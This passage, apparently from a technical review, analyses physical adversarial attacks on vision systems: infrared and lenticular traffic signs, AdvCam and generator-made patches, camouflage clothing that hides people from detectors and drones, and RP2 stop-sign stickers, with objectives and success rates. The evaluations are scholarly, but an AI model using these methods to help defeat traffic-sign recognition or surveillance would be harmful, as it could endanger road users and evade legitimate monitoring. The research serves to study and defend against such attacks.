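With a telephoto lens, though, a camera can resolve finer detail than a person can. The earlier telephoto example has about 127 pixels per degree, and *Foveation Pipeline for 360° Video-Based Telemedicine* describes a motorised camera that reaches about 192 at full zoom. At 40 m, a cell 5.5 mm wide fills one pixel of the example camera, but a person with the average eyesight that Ashraf and colleagues measured would have to come within about 30 m to make it out.

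Faint shading can escape notice even when its light and dark areas are large, because they differ too little for people to see, especially if one fades gradually into the other. A smooth shift of a few brightness levels might affect a network without anyone noticing. On a real object, though, shadows, reflections and dirt can easily cause larger shifts. The weaker ShapeShifter patterns came closer to this kind of shading by staying nearer to a stop sign's normal red, but they worked poorly.

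Stronger shading is easier to see but may still look ordinary. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studied shadows and patches of light that could plausibly fall on a traffic sign, though these were added digitally. A passer-by would have little reason to question a shadow, but the attacker has limited control over it. *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that attacks using natural light or a projector are vulnerable to changes in lighting.

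### Light that people cannot see

Infrared light is a clearer exception. People can see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nm, while typical camera sensors respond up to about 1,000 nm. A filter can block this near-infrared light, but some driver-assistance cameras use it to capture better images at night.

Kühr and colleagues attached a spinning bar of infrared lights to a traffic sign. The lights switch on and off as the bar turns, and a camera with a long enough exposure records a complete pattern, usually in red, purple or magenta. The researchers tested the attack on 12 image-recognition models at distances of up to 20 m and reported high success rates.

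The camera's exposure has to last for at least one full turn. At 25 turns per second, that is 40 milliseconds, much longer than a camera normally uses in daylight, so the attack is mainly limited to dawn and night. The device is also visible to anyone close enough. Kühr and colleagues describe it as transparent while it spins with the lights off, and say it covers a negligible part of the sign, but that doesn't mean nobody would notice it.

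They propose infrared filters as a defence. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) objects that filters would significantly impair cameras at night. It also found that infrared-absorbing film on a sign made the sign considerably harder to recognise in natural light.

### Signs that change with the viewing angle

In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) tried to show the driver and the camera different pictures by using lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards whose image changes when tilted. The printer cuts two pictures into thin strips and alternates them under a sheet of narrow lenses, so the picture a viewer sees depends on the viewing angle. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network, because the camera sees an ordinary traffic sign that is different from the one the driver sees.

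The researchers photographed three such signs indoors with a phone, from 1.9 m away and at three heights. Their system recognised each sign as the one meant for that angle, with high confidence.

The geometry is much less favourable on a road. With the lenses they used, the driver's and the camera's viewing angles have to differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees. Suppose the sign is level with the driver's eyes and the camera is a height h below them. At distance d, the difference is:

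angle = arctan(h / d)

The difference between the two viewing angles reaches 12.5 degrees only when d is less than about 4.5h. If the camera is half a metre below the driver's eyes, the car must be within 2.3 m of the sign. At 20 m, the angles differ by only 1.4 degrees, so the driver and the camera would normally see the same picture. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest mounting the sign at the driver's eye level, which keeps the driver's angle constant but does not solve this problem.

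### From unseen to dismissed

Outside these exceptions, an attacker who needs the camera to record a pattern must accept that people may see it too. The attacker then tries to give people a reason to ignore the pattern instead of hiding it. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) describes this as plausible deniability, since a leaf on a sign could have come from a nearby tree, while a sticker is clearly someone's work. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) proposes logos and cartoon characters as cover for patterns on T-shirts, because an odd-looking patch might prompt someone to comment on the shirt.

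Sitawarin and colleagues also made attacks that leave real traffic signs alone. They altered familiar logos so that a classifier would read them as traffic signs, then drove towards two printed examples with a camera behind the windscreen. The classifier gave the intended label in 52.5% of the frames in which the system detected a sign. For round signs that were blank except for shapes or words in optimised colours, the figure was 96.5%. A driver can see these objects but has no reason to mistake a logo for a speed limit sign.

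Some attacks look harmless until someone activates them. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, give the example of clothing that the wearer activates by heating it. They also note that some surveillance systems combine ordinary and thermal cameras, so a disguise may have to work in both kinds of image.

### Who is looking, and for how long

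A pattern that a driver ignores may still make someone else suspicious. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 40 m to a sign in about three seconds, and the driver has other things to watch. A pedestrian waiting to cross has longer to look, and a road worker knows what the sign should look like. A guard watching the camera's picture can see everything the camera recorded, including near-infrared light, which appears purple.

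*Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested altered stop signs on 60 people in a virtual-reality simulation of a self-driving car. Eye tracking showed that participants were significantly more aware of a pattern based on projected light than of a faint shadow, faint noise or Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. The stickers were visible but relatively inconspicuous in this setting. Virtual-reality headsets usually show fewer pixels per degree than the eye can resolve, so the study may underestimate how noticeable fine noise would be on a real sign.

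People may also notice a pattern without realising that it matters. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues showed 230 people with US driving licences pictures of road signs online. Some pictures contained almost invisible PGD noise, and others a clearly visible physical attack. Participants rated how well they and "current AI technology" would recognise each sign. They thought the AI was less capable than themselves but still overestimated its ability to read the attacked signs. A driver supervising an automated car might therefore see marks on a sign and still not expect the car to misread it.

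### How researchers measure naturalness

The norm bounds used for digital attacks are easy to calculate but measure visibility poorly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that shifting a picture slightly can produce a large norm even though the picture looks almost the same to people.

Suppose a picture is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with a black left half and a white right half. Moving the boundary by one pixel changes 100 pixels by 255 levels each, while adding noise of 16 levels changes all 10,000 pixels:

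| Change | Largest change to a pixel (L∞) | Euclidean distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary moved by one pixel | 255 | 2,550 |
| Noise of 16 levels | 16 | 1,600 |

The moved boundary is the larger change under both norms, although a viewer would be more likely to notice the noise. The norms also don't change with viewing distance.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that 27 of 32 widely cited papers used pixel norms, half of them because other papers had. Its tests on people gave reasons for caution about these norms and two common alternatives, structural similarity and comparisons based on neural networks. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) uses viewers' ratings to reject the norms, but considers existing image-quality measures a solid alternative. Both studies concern changes to image files, which are usually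 much fainter than a printed pattern.

Li and colleagues used human ratings to build a benchmark for how natural physical attacks look. They used a driving simulator to produce 2,688 pictures of cars. Some cars were clean, some had harmless painted designs, and the rest carried one of five published attacks. The pictures covered three distances and various angles, backgrounds and light levels. The 126 participants viewed pictures for 2.5 seconds each while a device tracked their gaze, then rated the naturalness of each one from 1 to 5. Each picture received at least ten ratings.

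Even the most natural attack averaged only 2.77, compared with 3.93 for clean cars. Since the clean cars also fell well short of 5, the simulator's graphics may have lowered all the scores. The ratings also depended on more than the pattern:

- Attacks looked more natural from farther away and in brighter light. Changing only the viewing conditions improved ratings by up to 35%.
- The order of the attacks could change. One called UPC scored higher overall than AdvCam, which imitates natural styles, but AdvCam could look more natural at 10 m.
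- Three of the attacks imitated an ordinary picture, such as a bird or a smile. Replacing it with a cat raised their ratings by 5% to 8%.
- Attacks scored lower when people's gaze stayed on the car. One attack designed to escape attention, DAS, did not produce noticeably different eye movements from the others.

A test at a single distance can therefore favour one attack over another, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for several conditions.

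Li and colleagues also used the ratings to check two automatic measures of how similar two pictures are. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas, while LPIPS compares how a trained network responds to each picture. Rank correlation with the human ratings is 1 if a measure orders the pictures as people do and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.46 for SSIM and only 0.11 for LPIPS. The researchers suggest that adversarial patterns may also mislead the networks inside measures like LPIPS. A network they trained on the ratings reached 0.75, but it fell to 0.43 on 504 photographs of real scenes, so it is not yet a good substitute for asking people.

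More recent studies report better results for disguised patterns, but under easier or narrower conditions. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) asked 32 people to rate traffic signs with patterns that imitated natural damage, and the ratings came close to those for real signs. Participants had unlimited time, which made the test stricter. However, the pictures were only 256 pixels wide, so they may not have shown flaws that someone standing near a sign would see.

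*IAP* (2025) tested whether people could notice a patch at all. It showed 28 people with a background in machine learning pairs of pictures and asked which, if either, contained an attack. They identified the new patches 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that the patches were imperceptible on a screen, since the participants knew what to look for and could compare each picture with a clean copy. The test did not include printed patches, which would need enough contrast to survive printing and photography.

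## Natural-looking styles

Some attackers make a visible pattern resemble something ordinary, such as rust on a sign or a dog on a T-shirt. This rules out many of the colours and shapes that would fool a network best, and it may require fine texture, which the camera loses at a distance.

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed one such method, AdvCam. (The 2026 study of face paint has the same title but is separate work.) AdvCam builds on style transfer, which redraws one picture with the colours and textures of another, for example to make a photograph look like an oil painting. The attacker supplies a reference picture, say of a rusty surface, and a mask that marks the area to change. AdvCam then fills that area with a rust texture arranged so that a classifier mislabels the picture.

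### How AdvCam combines disguise and attack

AdvCam searches for the altered picture x′ that minimises a sum of four terms, or losses:

L = (L_style + L_content + L_smooth) + λ × L_adv

The first three terms maintain the disguise. The style loss grows as the colours and textures differ more from those in the reference picture. The content loss compares x′ with the original photograph in the deeper layers of a network, which respond to larger shapes, so it helps keep a sign looking like the same sign. Attackers can omit the content loss if the area is small and blank. The smoothness loss is a form of total variation.

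The last term measures how far the attack still has to go. For a targeted attack it is:

L_adv = log P(correct label) − log P(attacker's label)

If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the attacker's label 0.01, the loss is about 4.5. If the probabilities change to 0.05 and 0.90, the loss falls to about −2.9.

To calculate the style loss, the software passes both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects. Each layer contains many filters, and each filter responds to one kind of feature wherever it occurs. The Gram matrix records how strongly each pair of filters responds in the same places:

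G(i, j) = sum over all positions of F_i × F_j

Suppose a layer has only two filters, one for brown and one for roughness, and the picture has four positions:

| Picture | Brown | Rough | G(brown, brown) | G(brown, rough) | G(rough, rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: rust on the left | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rust in other places | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
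| Smooth brown paint beside rough grey stone | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The style loss adds up the squared differences between the two matrices. It is 0 for the second picture and 8 for the third, because G(brown, rough) appears twice in the matrix and differs by 2 each time. The third picture has as much brown and as much roughness as the reference, but the two don't coincide as they do in the reference.

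Moving the rust around doesn't change the style loss, because the Gram matrix doesn't record position. The attacker can therefore put the stains where they help the attack. Real layers have many more filters, and AdvCam adds up the differences between Gram matrices over all the network's convolutional layers.

The weight λ sets how much disguise the attacker will give up for a stronger attack. Suppose a well-disguised version has a combined camouflage loss of 6,000 and an adversarial loss of 4, while a cruder version has 16,000 and −1. With λ = 1,000, the totals are 10,000 and 15,000, so the search selects the well-disguised version because its total is lower. With λ = 3,000, the totals are 18,000 and 13,000, and it selects the cruder one. Duan and colleagues started with λ at 1,000 and raised it in steps of 1,000, to at most 10,000, until the attack succeeded, which preserves as much of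 the disguise as a successful attack allows.

They tested different values of λ on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Raising λ increased the success rate by up to 20%, while enlarging the altered area from 40 × 40 to 120 × 120 pixels increased it by up to 40%. The classifier they attacked usually takes pictures 224 pixels wide, so those areas cover about 3% and 29% of the picture. An attacker who wants a stronger attack may therefore do better to enlarge the stain than to distort its style, if the larger stain still looks plausible.

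For printed patterns, AdvCam simulates changes of angle, size, colour and background. EOT would average the loss over these views, but AdvCam uses the worst one:

minimise (L_style + L_content + L_smooth) + max over views of λ × L_adv

In the earlier example of two patterns viewed from three distances, averaging favours the pattern that fails at one distance, while the worst-case rule favours the one that works at all three. But if no pattern can succeed in one of the simulated views, that view can dominate the search under the worst-case rule.

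### What viewers judged natural

Duan and colleagues made targeted adversarial versions of 150 photographs with AdvCam, with PGD noise limited to 16 levels, and with the method of *Adversarial Patch*. They discarded the versions that failed to fool the classifier. Then they showed the rest to 130 people online, one picture at a time, and asked whether each was natural and realistic. The success rates below follow from the number of pictures they kept:

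| Attack | Successful versions | Success rate | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint PGD noise | 132 of 150 | 88% | 77.3% |
| AdvCam | 122 of 150 | 81% | 80.7% |
| Plain patch | 101 of 150 | 67% | 19.0% |

Looking natural therefore lowered AdvCam's score by about 7 points compared with noise. AdvCam scored higher than the patch, but the comparison favours AdvCam because the patch had to fit in a circle inside the area AdvCam could use.

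AdvCam's 3.4-point lead over noise in the ratings could easily be chance, since the standard errors are about 1.5 points each. Duan and colleagues claim only that the two are equally stealthy. The gap between both of them and the plain patch is far too large to be chance. The study included no clean photographs, so we can't tell how natural viewers would have found an unaltered picture. They rejected almost a quarter of the pictures with faint noise, which suggests that they would have rejected some clean ones too.

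This test also made disguise easy for AdvCam, because the reference for each picture was another photograph of the same kind of object. A backpack, for example, took on the texture of a different backpack. All the pictures were digital. AdvCam's car designs did less well in the driving-simulator study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, where viewers found them less natural than clean cars.

Some of the digital examples put the pattern beside the object instead of on it. A classifier identified a revolver as toilet tissue when the picture included an altered price tag. It also identified a minivan as a traffic light when the minivan was parked in front of a wall with altered posters. An attacker who cannot touch the object could, in principle, alter its surroundings instead.

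### Printed stains, bark and a cartoon logo

For the physical tests, Duan and colleagues photographed each scene with a phone, computed a pattern and printed it on A3 or A4 paper. They put the print in place and took 20 photographs from various angles and distances. They computed the patterns on one VGG-19 classifier and tested them on another that was trained separately.

In the first task, a texture resembling tree bark had to make the classifier report a street sign. PGD noise succeeded only when it could change pixels by up to 128 of the 255 levels, which is easy to see. This was the strongest of four settings and eight times the limit in the viewing study. In the second task, the attack had to make the classifier label a sports jersey an Irish terrier. AdvCam succeeded with a logo of the cartoon character Pikachu, while noise failed even at 128 levels. In a third set of prints, stains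 in three styles made the classifier label a street sign a barbershop.

These tests are consistent with the earlier evidence that a printed perturbation needs much more contrast than a digital one. They provide little evidence about the effect of distance, because Duan and colleagues define a success rate for physical attacks but publish only examples of successful patterns, with no rate overall or at any distance. The examples could include patterns that worked in only two of 20 photographs as well as patterns that worked in 19.

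### Searching the outputs of an image generator

*Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) starts from a generative adversarial network (GAN) that already produces realistic pictures, whereas style transfer starts from a photograph and a texture. A GAN consists of a generator that makes pictures and a second network that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The trained generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture G(z), and nearby lists give similar pictures.

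Instead of changing the pixels of a patch, Hu and colleagues changed z:

minimise L_det(G(z)) + 0.1 × TV(G(z)), with every number in z between −τ and τ

Here L_det is the detector's highest score for a person in a picture that contains the patch, averaged over several pictures, and TV is total variation. The main generator, BigGAN, makes a picture of 128 × 128 pixels from 120 numbers, so the attacker controls those numbers instead of 49,152 colour values. If the chosen subject is "dog", most settings close to zero give something like a dog.

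The limit τ has a similar role to λ in AdvCam. The generator was trained on lists of random numbers, almost all between −3 and 3, so lists with numbers far outside that range tend to produce strange pictures. A larger τ allows a stronger attack but a less realistic dog. The usual setting, 50, is very loose. Hu and colleagues made five patches with different ranges and asked ten people to rank them by how natural they looked. The patches ranked as less natural were stronger attacks.

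They compared their patches with Thys and colleagues' unrestricted patch from 2019. The figures are the detector's average precision on photographs of people with the patches added digitally, so lower figures again mean a stronger attack.

| Detector | Plain grey patch | Natural-looking patch | Unrestricted patch | Cost of looking natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 9.9 points |
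| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 34.9% | 22.5% | 12.4 points |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5% | 10.0% | 8.7% | 1.3 points |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 9.7 points |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 5.4 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 42.5% | 39.4% | 3.1 points |

The table understates how much effectiveness patches lose by looking natural, for two reasons. Hu and colleagues designed a separate natural-looking patch for each detector, whereas a single unrestricted patch worked against all of them. The YOLOv4-tiny result also came from a lucky starting point. In the paper's *Supplemental Materials* (2021), three patches made from different starting points averaged 15.0%, which would make the loss about 12 points.

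The choice of disguise mattered even more. When Hu and colleagues replaced the dogs with cartoon faces from another generator, YOLOv4-tiny scored 34% to 40%. The patches' effectiveness also varied across other detectors. The one designed against YOLOv4-tiny lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 60.0%, hardly more effective than a grey rectangle.

Hu and colleagues consider some trade-off between natural appearance and attack strength inevitable. A detector trained on many photographs has learned to ignore most natural variation, so the more natural a patch looks, the closer it comes to something the detector ignores. This argument explains the general tendency well, but it doesn't determine how much strength a patch loses, because a picture that looks like a dog to people can still contain combinations of colour and shape that never occurred in training.

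Viewers found the generated patches more natural than unrestricted ones. In a survey of 24 people, two of the generated patches were judged natural by 67% and 75%, compared with 8% for the Thys patch and 50% for another unrestricted patch. In a second survey, of 24 other people, all of them judged a real photograph of a dog natural, and 63% said the same of a generated one. Both surveys showed the patches as separate pictures, so they did not test whether a patch on a shirt would attract attention.

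### The shirt at two metres

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues printed a 30 by 40 cm patch on a T-shirt. The wearer stood next to someone in an ordinary shirt, about 2 m from the camera, and both moved a step back and forth and side to side. YOLOv4-tiny detected the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame. It detected the wearer in 24% to 38% of frames indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors.

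Further tests in the supplement gave weaker results. When the wearer faced the camera, the detector found them in 39% of frames indoors and 51% outdoors. When the wearer turned their body outdoors, it found them in 82%. The average confidence for the front-facing wearer outdoors was 0.50, the same as the detection threshold, so the detector could find the wearer if the pattern became even slightly less effective.

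All the tests took place within a step or so of 2 m, and the detector used images only 416 pixels wide. If the camera had the 60-degree view of the earlier examples, the patch would cover about 54 × 72 pixels at 2 m but only 5 × 7 at 20 m, which would reduce a dog to a few coloured blocks.

Preparing such a patch for many views is difficult. Hu and colleagues trained one with several simulated changes at once, including creases, rotation, blur and partial covering. It scored 60% under the same changes, about the same as a plain white patch scored without them. They suspect that the generator's range of pictures is too limited to contain one that works under all these conditions. The table above doesn't show this drawback of looking natural because its tests used patches facing straight ahead. Training with blur alone often produced unrealistic pictures, so Hu and colleagues left blur out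 of their other patches.

*Patch of Invisibility* (2023) adapts the idea by searching a generator's outputs with an evolution strategy, which tries many small variations and moves towards the ones that score best. The attacker therefore needs the detector's outputs but not its gradients. The loss also includes a term that favours pictures a classifier recognises as a realistic object. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes TnT, an attack on classifiers that uses a generator trained on flowers. TnT patches succeeded up to three times as often as an earlier, undisguised type called LaVAN. A disguised patch can thus outperform an undisguised one, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the disguise weakens a patch.

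### Diffusion models

Hu and colleagues expected better generators to make their patches look as natural as real pictures. Since 2023, researchers have mostly turned to diffusion models, which make a picture by removing random noise step by step. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) uses one because earlier methods needed careful tuning to produce patches that were both stealthy and effective.

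Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder expands into pixels. The attacker changes the latent to lower the detector's score, and the decoder keeps the result looking like a picture. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) reports more natural patches than similar methods, with competitive attack performance both digitally and in print. The comparison is with other disguised patches, so it shows which disguise works better but not how much disguise weakens the attack.

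The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several variants. One changes the latent while simulating different views, so that the patch survives printing. Another alters the latent's frequency components at the last step. BadPatch starts from a picture the attacker chooses and tries to keep its style. A fourth method alters the entire picture instead of a patch, which suits an edited file better than a shirt or a sign.

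Using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee that an attack will work at a distance. The model's decoder can turn a change in the latent into a broad change of colour that a camera would still record from far away, but it also adds the sharp fur, petals and threads that make a picture convincing up close. Only testing can show how much of the attack depends on that detail.

Yan and colleagues took a simpler approach with their pedestrian patch, suppressing fine noise and matching it to the texture of ordinary clothes. They concede that the patch could look more natural and suggest disguising later versions as common patterns.

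### Camouflage for clothes and cars

Camouflage fabric suits the attacker well because it consists of irregular blotches in a few colours, people wear it as ordinary clothing, and nobody expects the blotches to have a particular shape.

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early method, UPC, that keeps its patterns close to photographs, for example of a dog, instead of using such blotches. After every step, UPC clips the pattern so that no pixel differs from the chosen photograph by more than ε. The same norm bound makes digital noise faint, but there it limits the change from the object's own surface. UPC's patterns can pass for printed designs on a shirt or a car.

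They tested the patterns on computer-generated people in 20 scenes, seen by 18 cameras under three levels of light, and then on volunteers. These are the shares of pictures in which Faster R-CNN correctly found a standing person:

| What the person wore | Virtual scenes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 98% | 100% |
| Unaltered natural pictures | 96% | 98% |
| Three adversarial patterns | 39% | 67% |
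| Seven adversarial patterns | 37% | 59% |
| Eight adversarial patterns | 7% | 17% |

Ordinary pictures on clothes had almost no effect. Army camouflage with a cap and goggles also had almost none, and detection with it was still 97% in the virtual scenes. The attack's effect therefore came from the adversarial changes, not from busy clothing. The attack also needed several patterns on the body at once. When Hu and colleagues tested a single UPC pattern as a patch, Faster R-CNN scored 61.9%, compared with 61.5% for plain grey. Their version of the detector may have differed, but the result suggests that UPC's individual patterns are weak and that it compensates by covering more of the person.

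Huang, Gao and colleagues do not report how strong the patterns would be without the limit, so it is unknown how much the natural look weakens them. They filmed volunteers walking towards the camera, and the detector found them in 865 of 3,693 frames (23%). They also decorated two cars and photographed them from 8 to 12 m. The detector recognised a car in 24% of these photographs and in all the photographs of undecorated cars. The patterns worked less well against other detectors. With patterns made against one version of Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 still found 69% of the virtual walkers.

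UPC became less effective as the camera moved away from the person, even though the simulated sizes during training varied by a factor of five. Huang, Gao and colleagues show this decline only as a curve and attribute it to the camera recording the pattern less well. They also found that motion blur weakened the attack.

Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, designed a camouflage fabric called AdvCaT. Its blotches come from a Voronoi diagram. The software scatters points over the fabric and gives every spot the colour of its nearest point, which divides the surface into flat-coloured areas. The attacker can move the points and change the colours, but cannot add noise inside an area.

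Choosing a colour from a short list causes a difficulty, because a jump from green to brown gives the search no gradient to follow. AdvCaT uses the Gumbel-softmax trick, which treats each choice as a mixture and gradually sharpens it. Suppose green, brown and black have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Leaving out the random variation that the trick adds, the weight of each colour is:

weight = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all colours

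At T = 1, the mixture is 67% green, 24% brown and 9% black, so small changes in the scores change the colour smoothly. At T = 0.2, it is over 99% green, so it can be printed as a single colour.

The AdvCaT team printed the fabric, sewed it into T-shirts and trousers, and reported high success rates against several detectors from multiple angles. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested AdvCaT on simulated people in many poses and reported much lower rates. Faster R-CNN missed the person only 3.6% of the time, and YOLOv8 11% to 16% of the time. The gap shows how much success depends on the conditions, but it doesn't prove that the original results were wrong, because researchers testing a competitor's method may not set it up as well as its inventors did.

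### VFACamou and the view from a drone

VFACamou, published in June 2026, uses a diffusion model to design clothing that hides people from drones. An example made with the prompt "trunk" resembles tree bark. The loss again combines attack and disguise:

L = L_det + λ × (L_colour + L_pattern)

L_det is the largest overlap between the person and any box that the detector confidently labels "person", so the attack succeeds if the box disappears, moves away or gets another label. L_colour pulls the texture towards military colours such as jungle green, desert yellow or urban grey. L_pattern compares the texture's local variance, a measure of contrast, with a target at several image sizes.

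Measuring a pattern at several sizes favours coarse structure. In the earlier total variation example, the fine checkerboard A and the coarser pattern B both have a variance of 0.25. Halving their size lowers A's variance to zero but leaves B's unchanged. If the target is 0.25 at both sizes, only A incurs a penalty.

In simulation, Faster R-CNN missed the person in 93.0% of cases with the VFACamou texture, but in only 59.0% when the texture was trained without varying the person's size. That is a large difference, given that the four sizes varied by a factor of at most 1.5, equivalent to moving a camera from 20 to 30 m away. The result gives some support to the idea that patterns stop working at a distance in large part because they weren't trained for changes of scale.

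It is unclear how much looking natural weakens the attack. The disguise terms raised the colour match with the surroundings from 64% to 75%, but the team did not report the attack's success rate without them. They also did not ask people how noticeable the clothing was. The attack was also less consistent than they suggest. A version designed against YOLOv8 made that detector miss 67% of people, but YOLOv9 missed only 14%. An earlier attack with less natural textures, also trained against YOLOv8, did better on five of the eight detectors.

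For the physical test, one person wore the printed shirt and trousers while a drone filmed from changing distances and angles. The team reports that the clothing stayed effective, but the results combine frames from the whole video, so they can't show at which distances or angles the effect weakens.

### Whether distance removes the disguise or the attack

Natural styles might fail at long range because they can reintroduce the kind of fine detail that made faint noise fail. AdvCam's style loss, for example, includes the network's early layers, which respond to fine detail, so it penalizes a version of rust or bark without any grain.

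Suppose a stain on a road sign has blotches 100 mm wide and a grain of random 2 mm specks, and both differ from their surroundings by 30 levels. For the camera from the earlier calculations, the averaging formula gives a grain contrast of about 10 levels at 10 m and 2.5 at 40 m. The blotches keep almost all their contrast except at their edges, so from 40 m the camera records smooth blotches.

Losing the grain at a distance does little harm to the disguise, because a person standing near the sign still sees the grain. The loss weakens the attack only if the adversarial effect depends on the grain. An attacker can avoid this by putting the effect in the position, shape and colour of the blotches and using the grain as decoration. The Gram matrix allows this because it doesn't constrain where the blotches go.

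*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) goes further and claims that meaningful, object-like patterns survive physical imaging better than random-looking ones, citing UPC, ShapeShifter and Hu and colleagues' patches as examples. Object-like designs tend to have large shapes, but these help the attack only if the network responds to them. UPC gives reason for caution because it weakens with distance and blur. Its pattern is a photograph of a dog plus limited changes to each pixel, and those changes may lie partly in fine detail even if the photograph does not. The large shapes that survive would then be those of the dog, which has almost no effect on the detector.

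Hu and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. When they blurred three patches they had not designed to withstand blur, the detector's average precision rose from 15.0% to 20.0%, compared with 64.7% for an unpatterned grey patch. The blurred patches kept most of their effect, which suggests that the attack relied mainly on broader colours and shapes, although neither the paper nor its supplement gives the strength of the blur. The patches also worked better on people who appeared smaller. Average precision was 16.9% for people whose boxes covered less than a fifth of the picture and 27.6% for larger ones. Software had shrunk the patches in these pictures, so the test covers the change of scale but not haze, lens blur or sensor noise.

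Coarse pattern is easiest to separate from fine noise in camouflage fabric, which has no fine detail to lose at distance. If a pattern like AdvCaT's had 100 colour areas per square metre, each would average about 100 mm across and span about four of the example camera's pixels at 40 m. Bagley and colleagues suggest also putting their superpixel patterns on clothing to improve strength and stealth. Their patches still tended to weaken with distance, so coarse areas do not guarantee success at long range.

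The attacker also has fewer areas to work with, since a shirt front of half a square metre would hold only about 50 blotches of that size, each in one of a few colours. Smaller blotches would give the search more freedom, but the camera would have to be closer to tell them apart. AdvCaT and VFACamou deal with this partly by covering both shirt and trousers, which looks normal for camouflage but would look odd for a single dog picture.

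## Changes confined to letters, stickers and eyeglass frames

An attacker can alter only the part of an object where people expect a marking or an accessory, such as graffiti on a sign or the frame of a pair of glasses. Inside that region the colours can be as strong as the printer allows, because nobody expects graffiti to match the sign underneath it. Eykholt and colleagues call this hiding the perturbation "in the human psyche". However, the attacker has fewer pixels to change than with a rust texture or a camouflage fabric, which alters the look of a whole surface.

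### The objective behind the road-sign stickers

Eykholt and colleagues' road-sign stickers and their faded-looking stop-sign poster come from a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). The group published it in several versions. In the version of August 2017, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, search for the perturbation δ that minimises:

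λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + Σ J(f(xᵢ + M·δ), y*)

- M is the mask, a grid the size of the classifier's input, with a 1 wherever the pattern may go and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M pixel by pixel removes any change outside the allowed region. If three pixels of δ are 40, −25 and 60 and the mask reads 0, 1, 1, then M·δ is 0, −25, 60.
- ‖M·δ‖ is the size of the change inside the mask, and λ sets how heavily size counts against the pattern. There is no fixed norm bound, so a low λ allows very strong colours.
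- NPS is the printability score described earlier.
- J is the loss, which is low when the classifier f gives the attacker's label y*. The sum runs over photographs x₁, x₂ and so on, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, so one pattern has to work in all of them. For the poster there were 34 photographs.

The 2018 version replaces the sum with an average over real photographs and simulated changes in cropping, brightness and shape. It also adds an alignment function T, so the last term becomes the average of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*). If the sign is tilted in a photograph, T tilts the pattern to match.

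The position of the mask matters as well as its shape. To find a good position, Eykholt and colleagues first let the pattern cover the whole sign and measured its size with the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all the pixels. Under this norm, changing one pixel by 8 levels counts the same as changing four pixels by 2 levels each, so the search concentrates on the pixels that influence the classifier most. They then placed the mask over those pixels and searched again with the L2 norm. This spreads the change more evenly within the mask, because the L2 norm counts the single large change as 8 and the four small ones together as only 4.

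### Stop signs photographed from 5 to 40 feet

Evtimov and colleagues tested three patterns meant to make a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. One was a faint pattern covering the whole face of a poster of a stop sign. The other two were sets of stickers on a real sign, one forming the words "LOVE HATE" and the other made up of two black and two white rectangles. The team photographed each version from 15 positions with a phone, cropped each photograph to the sign and shrank it to the classifier's input size of 32 by 32 pixels.

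The classifier gave the attacker's label in all 15 photographs for both the poster and the rectangles, and in 10 of 15 (66.7%) for the lettering. It recognised the clean signs every time, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate these rates.

All five failures of the lettering were at 5 or 10 feet (1.5 or 3 m), with none from 15 feet (4.6 m) onwards. The classifier reported a stop sign in four of them and a yield sign in the fifth. If five failures were distributed at random among the 15 photographs, all of them would be in the eight closest only about 2% of the time.

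The angles varied most at close range, from 0 to 60 degrees at 5 feet, while from 25 feet onwards every photograph was straight on. Comparing only the straight-on photographs removes this difference. The table gives the probability that the classifier assigned to the attacker's label:

| Distance | Poster | Lettering | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | 86% | 27% | 64% |
| 10 ft | 86% | 48% | 77% |
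| 15 ft | 81% | 54% | 79% |
| 20 ft | 83% | 62% | 68% |
| 25 ft | 76% | 58% | 67% |
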